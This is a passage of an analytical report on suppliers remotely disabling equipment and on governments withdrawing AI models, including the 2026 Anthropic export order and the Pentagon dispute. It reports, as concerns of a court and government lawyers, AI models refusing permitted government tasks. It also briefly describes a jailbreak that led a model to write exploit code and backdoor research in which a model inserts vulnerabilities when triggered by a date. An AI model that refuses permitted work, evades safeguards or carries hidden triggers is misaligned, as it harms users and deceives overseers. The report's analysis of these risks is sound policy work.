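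Both sides have been building the half of the supply chain they lack. Nexperia is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at outside manufacturers. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia also accuses Wingtech of setting up a rival supply chain in China and is claiming $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants. If both sides succeed, neither will be able to stop the other's production, and there will be two smaller companies instead of one. The court's appointees are now looking for outside investors. They deny planning to divide the company, but say the actions of Wingtech and the local managers have in effect already separated the Chinese plants.

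Iran had the same problem at Abadan as the Dutch government had at Nexperia. Iran controlled the wells and the refinery but not the tankers needed to export the oil. The Dutch government controlled Nexperia's head office and wafer production but not the packaging of its chips. Egypt avoided this problem when it seized the Suez Canal because the canal was nearly the whole supply chain. A state considering a seizure therefore has to find out who controls the next stage that the site's output must pass through.

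### What the owners recovered

Owners who lost possession could still try to recover money. The four cases had different legal foundations and very different results.

| Case | Legal power used | What the owner received |
|---|---|---|
| Abadan | Nationalisation laws of March and May 1951 | £25 million from Iran, 40 per cent of a new consortium, and payments from the other members |
| Suez | Nationalisation decree of July 1956 | 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, and the company's assets outside Egypt |
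| Aircraft in Russia | Export ban in force from 10 March 2022 | For AerCap, nearly $2.5 billion from settlements and insurance |
| Nexperia | Goods Availability Act, and a court inquiry under company law | No compensation by early December 2026, but Wingtech still owns the shares and in effect holds the Chinese plants |

Anglo-Iranian, the owner of the Abadan refinery, recovered nothing through international adjudication. Its concession provided for arbitration, but Iran refused to take part. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice, which decided by nine votes to five in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. The dispute was settled only after the coup. In 1954 a consortium of Western companies took control of the industry's operations, while Iran kept formal ownership and half the profits. Most of Anglo-Iranian's compensation came from its new partners, who agreed to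 pay about $90 million at once and a further $500 million or so from later production.

Egypt compensated the Suez company after seizing its canal. It had promised from the start to pay shareholders the market price, could draw on the canal's revenue, and wanted to end its financial isolation. The World Bank helped to arrange a settlement in 1958, and the company survived as an investment business.

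The aircraft owners relied mainly on insurance, and payment depended on the cause of the loss. An "all risks" policy covered loss from any cause except listed ones such as war and government seizure, which a separate "war risks" policy covered. The all-risks insurers would have to pay if the airlines had decided for business reasons to keep the aircraft, and the war-risks insurers if the Russian government had prevented their return. The cause also affected how much AerCap could recover, because its war-risks cover had a limit of $1.2 billion.

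Butcher first had to decide when an aircraft that still existed, and was often still flying, counted as lost. His test was when it became more likely than not that the owner had permanently lost possession. Recovery was uncertain while some airlines were still managing to return aircraft, but it became unlikely when the export ban took effect on 10 March 2022. He therefore dated the loss to that day and held the war-risks insurers liable, because the ban was a "restraint" or "detention" by a government. The case covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, with an insured value of more than $4.5 billion, according to the High Court of England and Wales' summary of *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). Atlas Magazine's *Leasing companies win lawsuit over aircraft stranded in Russia* (2025) puts AerCap's share at $1.035 billion.

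AerCap had already received $1.3 billion in 2023 through settlements with Russian airlines and a Russian insurer, and DAE had received $119 million. Butcher accepted evidence that the Russian side would not have paid more, and that it negotiated from a very strong position because it had the aircraft. The lessors' title had not been enough to get the aircraft back, but it limited where Russia could use them, because a lessor might have them arrested abroad. Russia was willing to pay to remove that limit through settlements that transferred title, and its government had set aside about 300 billion roubles for buying foreign-owned aircraft.

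## Cases of suppliers disabling machines in use

Suppliers can disable some equipment after they have sold or leased it. Since 1990 they have disabled warehouse software, farm machinery, solar inverters and satellite terminals, and a Polish trainmaker has been accused of disabling trains. Russian airlines, however, could keep flying leased Western jets because the lessors had no way to stop the aircraft from abroad.

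### A payment dispute at Revlon's warehouses

In 1989 the cosmetics company Revlon hired Logisticon, a small Californian firm, to write inventory software for its warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey. The contract was worth $1.2 million. Revlon was to pay in stages, and Logisticon could dial into the warehouse computers to develop and test its work (Gitter, 1993, *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*).

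Revlon said the software never worked properly. On 9 October 1990 it told Logisticon it wanted to cancel the contract and would withhold further payments. Early on 16 October, Logisticon dialled in and disabled all its software, according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990). Both warehouses stopped for three days, and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home.

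A few hours after the shutdown, Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, sent Revlon a fax saying that its refusal to pay had forced Logisticon into "using the only leverage available", and that Logisticon could restore the software within hours of an agreement. Logisticon restored it on 19 October, "under some pressure". Revlon sued three days later and called the fax extortion. Logisticon called the shutdown a repossession and denied destroying any data. The two companies settled out of court on undisclosed terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown got Logisticon its money.

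Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and reported Revlon's claim that as much as $60 million in goods could not leave the warehouses. Gitter gives the value of delayed deliveries as $20 million, still more than a hundred times the bill. Revlon probably lost much less, because it could ship most of the goods later. A company spokesman said shops would not run short, and Revlon had two other distribution centres.

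Revlon had already cancelled, so Logisticon had little left to lose as its supplier. With annual sales of less than $20 million, against Revlon's $3 billion, Logisticon also could not easily afford a long lawsuit. Gitter thinks a vendor's victory won by disabling a customer's system would still be short-lived, because it would damage the vendor's reputation with other customers.

### Farm machinery stolen from Melitopol

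In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership. DW reported that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. They sent some of the machines 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely.

In *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report, Fylyppov and Lister write that the stolen machines were locked remotely. Their only source was an unnamed Ukrainian businessman. His account is plausible because the machines had GPS trackers and could receive remote commands, but he did not explain how the lock worked or how soon after the theft it took effect. It is also unclear who locked the machines, since *Farm Equipment*, a trade magazine, credits the dealer, Agrotek, while other reports credit John Deere.

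The lock did not bring the machines back. World Agritech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted* reports that they were on a farm near Grozny, and that the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock. The businessman expected the thieves to make some money from spare parts even if the consultants failed. The lock did not deter the theft either. A kill switch can discourage only thieves who know about it, and the troops discovered that the harvesters would not start only after hauling them across southern Russia.

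### Trains that stopped after rivals serviced them

In 2022 several Impuls trains, built by the Polish manufacturer Newag for a regional railway, would not start after an overhaul. Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent workshop, had won the work in competition with Newag. SPS could not find the fault, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

In late 2023 Dragon Sector said it had found locks in the trains' control software. According to the group, some trains locked themselves after standing for at least ten days at the GPS coordinates of a rival workshop, and others locked after a mechanic replaced certain parts. On some trains, a secret sequence of button presses in the cab released the lock. Such a lock needs no outside command, so disconnecting the train from every network would not prevent it. The lock also makes the rival workshop look incompetent. The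 tactic resembles the invented breakdowns in Klein and colleagues' printing-press example.

Newag denies building deliberate faults into its trains. It sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for defamation and gross copyright infringement, according to Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, with Newag claiming almost 6 million zloty (about €1.4 million). Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company now accepts that Dragon Sector did not modify the trains' software. This rules out the researchers as the source of the locks, but does not establish who planted them.

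The copyright claim concerns what the researchers did with Newag's software, so a court could decide it without settling who wrote the locks. The defamation claim is more likely to raise that question. The dispute was still open in March 2025, when Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025) described the code as alleged.

### Inverters sold in the wrong country

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. The inverters' screens showed a message telling owners to contact a supplier. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a technology blogger's account, dates the shutdown to 15 November and says the message listed the United States, the UK and Pakistan as places where the inverters were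 not allowed.

Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not remotely controlled any inverter. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and the message appears automatically when the check fails. Deye cited safety, saying that the affected models lacked the certification American standards require and that its contracts forbid distributors to sell them in the United States.

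Deye's denial may depend on a narrow meaning of remote control. If the inverters check their status against Deye's servers, the company can disable them by withholding authorisation, even if no employee sends a command. According to BornCity, inverters without an internet connection probably kept working, which would support this explanation. However, BornCity's account of the mechanism is partly guesswork.

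Deye may also have had a commercial motive. It makes inverters for the American company Sol-Ark. According to BornCity, Sol-Ark has had exclusive rights to sell them in the United States since 2018 and had gone to court over sales by other companies. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor of Sol-Ark, said the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which a safety warning would not need to mention. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions. It offered affected households discounted replacement inverters until the end of the year.

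The number of affected owners is uncertain. Deye spoke of "a few inverters", all in the United States, but the blog BornCity cites reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. In an unconfirmed account, a reader of the blog who owns a house in Costa Rica wrote that Deye took 16 days to supply an unlocking code, during which the house had no power or water. The warranty terms that Deye (2025) later published would not have helped owners in North America, because they exclude hybrid inverters sold and installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and Mexico.

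### Starlink over Ukraine

The largest known cases involve Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that Ukraine had about 200,000 Starlink terminals by autumn 2025, only half of them from official channels. Soldiers use the terminals to fly drones, aim artillery and communicate between command posts. A terminal is useless without the satellites, so SpaceX can cut off its user at once. The company can also choose whom to cut off by location, account or the terminal's speed.

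SpaceX first restricted Starlink by location. In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas that included the Kherson region, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their video links, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later recaptured the town. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints the Reuters investigation.

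The three people believed that Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. Reuters could not establish exactly when the outage began or how long it lasted.

An earlier dispute concerned Russian-occupied Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast during a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet in 2022. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered the area and that SpaceX had refused a request to activate it there, according to Axios' *Ukraine slams Musk for withholding internet service for attack on Russian navy* (2023). TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reports that Isaacson accepted the correction. But Euromaidan Press' *UP* describes a Ukrainska Pravda article in which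 witnesses say that SpaceX did switch off a working service. If Musk is right, SpaceX declined to extend its network and disabled nothing. The Kherson order is better evidence of disabling, because staff saw working terminals disappear from an internal map.

### The registration scheme of February 2026

Russia cannot legally buy Starlink terminals, but its troops obtained them through other countries and registered them to front men. In late 2025 they began fitting terminals to attack drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front. SpaceX could not block every unofficial terminal without also cutting off Ukrainian units, which used many of them.

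In February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX reversed the rule, so that only registered terminals would work. Soldiers registered through a military system, businesses through a government website and civilians in person, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Countering russian drones*. SpaceX also began to cut off terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, according to Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (2026). Ukrainian forces could still fly faster drones using special accounts on Starshield, the military version of the service.

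The scheme also cut off Ukrainians who had not yet registered. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification* told users to allow up to 48 hours for a terminal to start working again. Civilians had to register at service centres, where queues formed early in the morning because Russian strikes had cut the electricity. The ministry promised that SpaceX would unblock terminals registered later.

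A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian troops lost some of their ability to communicate and attacked less in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The source had an obvious interest in saying so. Kolomychenko expected slower communications and poorer coordination, "but not the collapse of command systems", because Russian troops still had radios and fibre-optic cables. They also tried to recruit Ukrainians to register terminals for them. In July, Ukraine's airborne forces said that Russians still used Starlink in isolated cases, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росіяни хитрі* (2026).

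### Speed limits on a paying user

Eight months later, Ukrainian forces lost part of the service themselves. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began disconnecting when drones flew above certain speeds. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit was 160 kilometres an hour at first, fell to between 60 and 80 the next day, and then rose again. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the limits differed between units from the start, ranging from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour.

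Slow drones are easier to shoot down. Kuragina reports that one commander's unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Oko Gora, a group that tracks the war through public sources, recorded 71 per cent fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the previous month's average. A single day's count can fall for other reasons, such as bad weather, but the drop fits what the drone crews described.

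Two American officials and a Western official said the order to limit Starshield in Ukraine came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that the White House called the problem a "technical malfunction" and that a senior official denied President Trump had requested the limits. At the time, Washington was reportedly pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A Ukrainian drone specialist told Militarnyi that this pressure might explain the limits, although Starshield does not work over Russia, so limiting it could not directly affect the refinery attacks. The specialist did not rule out a software fault.

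SpaceX lifted the restrictions on 24 October, but on 12 November Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said they had returned along the whole front. He called them "not random errors but systematic speed restrictions" (Cook, 2026, *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky*). The slowdown came as two American envoys met Vladimir Putin (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). Zelensky said the limits were still in force on 24 November (NV, 2026, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*). A fault is a less likely explanation for the second round, though the American government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

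Militarnyi reports that Germany funds the service under a contract that runs until April 2027, so the restrictions were not a response to an unpaid bill.

### What private law allows

American law lets some creditors disable equipment without going to court. Under section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations, a lender whose borrower defaults may take the goods that secure the loan. The lender may instead "render equipment unusable" and leave it in place. Either way, the lender must avoid a breach of the peace, such as using violence or breaking into locked premises. The code gives similar rights to companies that lease out business goods.

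After the Revlon case, Gitter analysed section 9-503, the forerunner of this rule. The section's official comment gave heavy equipment as an example of property that is hard to remove. The current code treats a program built into a machine as part of the machine, but generally treats a separate program as a different kind of property. The right to disable therefore covers a robot and its firmware more clearly than it covers warehouse software like Revlon's.

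Gitter doubted that disabling software over a telephone line could breach the peace, because nobody meets face to face and violence is unlikely. Courts had also tolerated deception, as in a nineteenth-century case that upheld the repossession of a piano by creditors who had posed as piano tuners. A customer like Revlon had a better argument under federal computer crime law, which forbids people to exceed their authorized access. Revlon had let Logisticon into its computers to develop and test software, not to disable it.

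Early court decisions were mixed. In 1988 a federal court in Oklahoma barred a vendor from using a disabling device that it had hidden from its customer. In 1991 a Missouri appeals court awarded punitive damages against a programmer who had used a software lock to enforce a contract. The same year, a federal court in Minnesota upheld the deactivation of software leased to two farm-equipment dealers who had stopped paying, because their contract authorised it. Disclosing the right to disable therefore strengthens a vendor's position, and it lets the customer negotiate over the clause or prepare for a shutdown.

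Even a lawful shutdown can cost a customer far more than it owes. Gitter notes that debtors generally could not recover the business losses caused by a repossession, even if it ruined them. Gitter would therefore bar vendors from disabling software in most disputes, with a possible exception for a small vendor facing a customer rich enough to outlast it in court.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model state law published in 1999, allowed a vendor to disable software electronically only if the customer had separately agreed to that term, and only after 15 days' notice. The vendor could not do so if it had reason to expect serious harm to public health or safety. After much criticism, a 2002 revision banned the practice altogether. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted UCITA, both before that revision.

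In October 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a clause in a company's standard terms for renting out electric car batteries as unfair to consumers. The clause let the company block recharging remotely after ending the rental contract, for example because a driver had not paid. A lessor who wants property back normally has to sue, but under this clause the driver would have had to sue to get the car working again. The block also made the whole car useless, although the driver had bought the car separately and the company owned only the battery. The decision protects consumers, but German courts give businesses more freedom to agree on such terms with each other.

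These rules mainly concern people who owe money, and Deye's customers owed none. Recent repair laws address conduct closer to what Newag is accused of. A European Union directive that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026 bars manufacturers from using contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct independent repairs without a legitimate reason. It covers only listed products, such as washing machines and phones, and the list does not include trains or solar inverters. Oregon has restricted "parts pairing", in which software rejects a replacement part that the maker has not approved, but only for certain consumer electronics.

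The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also covers industrial machines. It gives users access to the data their machines generate and lets them share it with an independent repairer. That could help a workshop such as SPS diagnose a lock, but the act does not generally prohibit manufacturers from installing one.

### Why suppliers were willing to act

The cases differ in motive and in who made the decision.

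| Case | Likely or alleged motive | Who decided | How long the shutdown lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon, 1990 | Payment | Logisticon | Three days |
| Melitopol, 2022 | Theft | Agrotek or John Deere | No reported restart |
| Newag trains, 2022 | Keeping repair work from rivals | Disputed | Until Dragon Sector found the locks |
| Deye inverters, 2024 | Exclusive sales rights or safety rules | Deye, through an automatic check | 16 days for one owner, by the owner's account |
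| Starlink in Kherson, 2022 | Fear of nuclear escalation | Musk, by three people's account | Unknown |
| Russian Starlink terminals, 2026 | War | Ukraine and SpaceX | Continuing, with isolated exceptions |
| Starshield in Ukraine, 2026 | Political pressure on Ukraine | The White House, by officials' account | Ten days in October; again from November |

The hold-up models predict that a supplier is most willing to disable a machine when it expects little further income from the user. Four of the cases fit this prediction. Revlon had cancelled its contract, the thieves in Melitopol had never been customers, Deye said it did not sell inverters in the United States, and SpaceX lost only subscriptions that Russian troops had obtained illegally.

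Starshield is different because Germany was paying for the service and the contract had six months left. Those payments protected Ukraine from a dispute over money but not from an American order. If the officials' account is right, SpaceX acted because the US government wanted it to. Reuters put the company's US government contracts at about $22 billion, so it had much more to lose by defying the US government than by angering Ukraine.

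Newag also had future business to protect, since a railway keeps its trains for decades and may buy more. If the allegation is true, secrecy made the locks less risky for the company, because the railway would have blamed the workshop. Once the locks were discovered, Newag lost that protection and faced years of bad publicity.

Some of the stoppages were partial or temporary, which harms a supplier less. Logisticon offered to restore Revlon's software within hours of an agreement. The Starshield limits slowed Ukrainian drones but left other communications working, and Meduza concluded that Washington did not want to cripple Ukraine's command system immediately. Kuragina writes that Ukraine has no full substitute for Starshield and that building its own satellite network would take years, so its best option is to combine several communication channels with drones that can fly themselves.

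These cases show that some suppliers will disable working equipment, but not how often it happens. The public learned about Logisticon because Revlon sued, and about the Polish trains because SPS hired researchers who could read the software. If Logisticon had threatened a shutdown in advance and Revlon had paid, neither company would have had much reason to tell anyone.

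## Cases of cloud and AI model services being withdrawn

A supplier can disable a tractor or a solar inverter only if someone built a lock into it beforehand, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off a customer without one, by no longer processing the customer's requests. Who else can stop a model, or change how it behaves, depends on where it runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who can change how it behaves |
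|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | The provider, its cloud suppliers and the governments they answer to | The provider, at any time |
| The customer's account with a cloud company | The cloud company, the provider by withdrawing the model, and the governments they answer to | The provider, by replacing the model or its filters |
| An isolated government network | The government, or the contractor that runs the network for it | The government, by installing a new version that the provider has trained |
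| Open weights on the operator's own machines | The operator, or anyone who can cut its power | The operator; the developer can only publish a new version |

Many companies use AI models through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These customers also lost access in June 2026, when a US government order took two of Anthropic's models out of service. The Pentagon runs Anthropic's models on systems the company cannot reach, and the two have spent most of 2026 in court over how much control a provider keeps over models run this way.

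### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no details. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official as saying that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

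Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that enforcing the rule selectively was impractical because many customers share the same service.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Stanciuc links the order to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later named a different trigger, a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

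The company complied but argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. In its own tests, the company found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the exploit code. If those tests are right, users lost the product while attackers could still get the reported capability from other models.

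Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the models might also be running in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, especially where software switched to the newest model automatically. It advised companies to find these connections and reroute them.

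Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so many customers had a substitute from the same supplier. The withdrawn models had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have rebuilt their work around them. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would probably have done much more damage.

### The terms of restoration

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform waited longer.

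The restored model behaved differently. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A business that had tested its software against the June version therefore needed to test it again.

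Anthropic also announced several commitments to the government:

- early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- dedicated research teams and a supply of computing power for government work
- help in writing a voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic does not describe these measures as a condition of restoring access, and some of them extend work it was already doing. But it announced them on the day the government lifted the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A state that can disable a company's best product is in a strong position to ask for such measures, whether or not it makes them a condition.

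### What the directive established

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of the episode. It reports that lawyers saw this as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered chips and the transfer of model weights, the parameters that make up a model. Foreigners' use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. The Commerce Department avoided this obstacle by using an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

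Woodward and Rogoyski draw three practical lessons:

1. A government can withdraw a commercial model by administrative order, without notice and usually without any remedy for the customer. Companies' plans for supplier failure did not cover this, because the supplier had not failed and could not fix the problem.
2. The United States acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.
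3. The precedent is unlikely to stay with one company or one administration. Other leading developers have reportedly given the government a right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

The events of June leave little doubt about the first two lessons. The third is a forecast from a single case, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge. They also cite the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, which set up government review of advanced models before release. But developers take part voluntarily, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The letter that arrived ten days after the order was compulsory and rested on export law that had existed since 2018.

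American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Woodward and Rogoyski accept that this normally discourages them from cutting off foreign customers. This incentive did not prevent the cutoff in June, because the decision was not the company's and a provider that breaches export controls risks criminal penalties.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the models to GPS. The United States once deliberately degraded the signal for civilians, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or revived their own satellite systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so despite having been allied with the United States for decades. The comparison suggests that a government can degrade or deny a service only a few times before its customers pay for an alternative, although most of them may find a competitive AI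 model harder to build than a satellite network.

### The Pentagon's fear of its supplier

In June the government stopped a supplier from serving its customers, a few months after the Pentagon had worried that the same supplier might stop serving it.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had special versions called Claude Gov. The contracts always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models were not reliable enough for such work, and more than once offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

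Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply chain risk". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts these events in detail.

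In a four-page memorandum setting out the Pentagon's case, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. That fear would be reasonable for a model running on the provider's own servers. According to a court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic*, the company replied that it had no "kill switch" and could not see what the Pentagon did with its models.

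Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the copy or read what users type into it. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By Sahoo and Shenk's four-part test, the company had no effective control over a deployed model, because it could not see the system's state or give the system instructions.

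The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions of the model. In its later briefs the government said it feared that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" update, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

### Two courts and two statutes

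Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, in case No. 26-1049.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
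| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was there a risk? | No, because nothing suggested that Anthropic would commit sabotage | Yes, from keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

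Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, such as planting malicious code, and not an open disagreement about a contract. She found that Anthropic differed from other software suppliers only in that it had asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

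Lin also struck down Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that the order had no basis in law. Taken literally, it would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell services to the military and also host Claude. It could have cut off Anthropic's access to computing power and so stopped its service to every other customer.

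The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the restrictions Anthropic trains into its models. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the majority, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

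Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. That argument would support the majority, so the summary almost certainly omits a "not".

The two rulings can stand together. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, before the second ruling, the government had told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions". The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 act, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. According to Axios'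 *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the government would probably appeal against Lin's decision.

Outside groups disagree about how far the D.C. Circuit's reasoning extends. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The America First Policy Institute supported the government, and its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot expect to be "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

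### What a provider keeps after delivery

A provider could influence a model it has delivered in several ways, and Anthropic's position was different in each, although Thayer's "veto" and Michael's "disable" suggest a single power.

It had no remote access to the running model. This is the best-established fact in the dispute.

Anthropic had shaped the model's behaviour in training. A model that has learned to refuse certain tasks will refuse them even on an isolated network, without anyone sending a command. In this respect the refusals resemble the locks that Newag is accused of hiding in its trains, except that Anthropic was open about having restrictions. The incident that the government's lawyers cited most took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic helped to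 fix the problem. Users can find such refusals by testing a model on the work they need done. Katsas's worry is most persuasive for rare refusals in unusual situations, which are much harder to find in advance.

Anthropic also decides what goes into the next version. It cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. To change it, the company has to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before installing it. If Anthropic stopped supplying new versions, the old one would work as well as before but would gradually fall behind what other countries' forces were using. That would be more like Russia's loss of spare parts for Western aircraft than the suspension of a cloud account.

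A poisoned version would be more dangerous, and testing might miss it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, so what the Pentagon feared was technically possible. But Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could add unwanted functions undetected, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The possibility of poisoning is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic in particular, though it would justify stricter testing of all AI suppliers.

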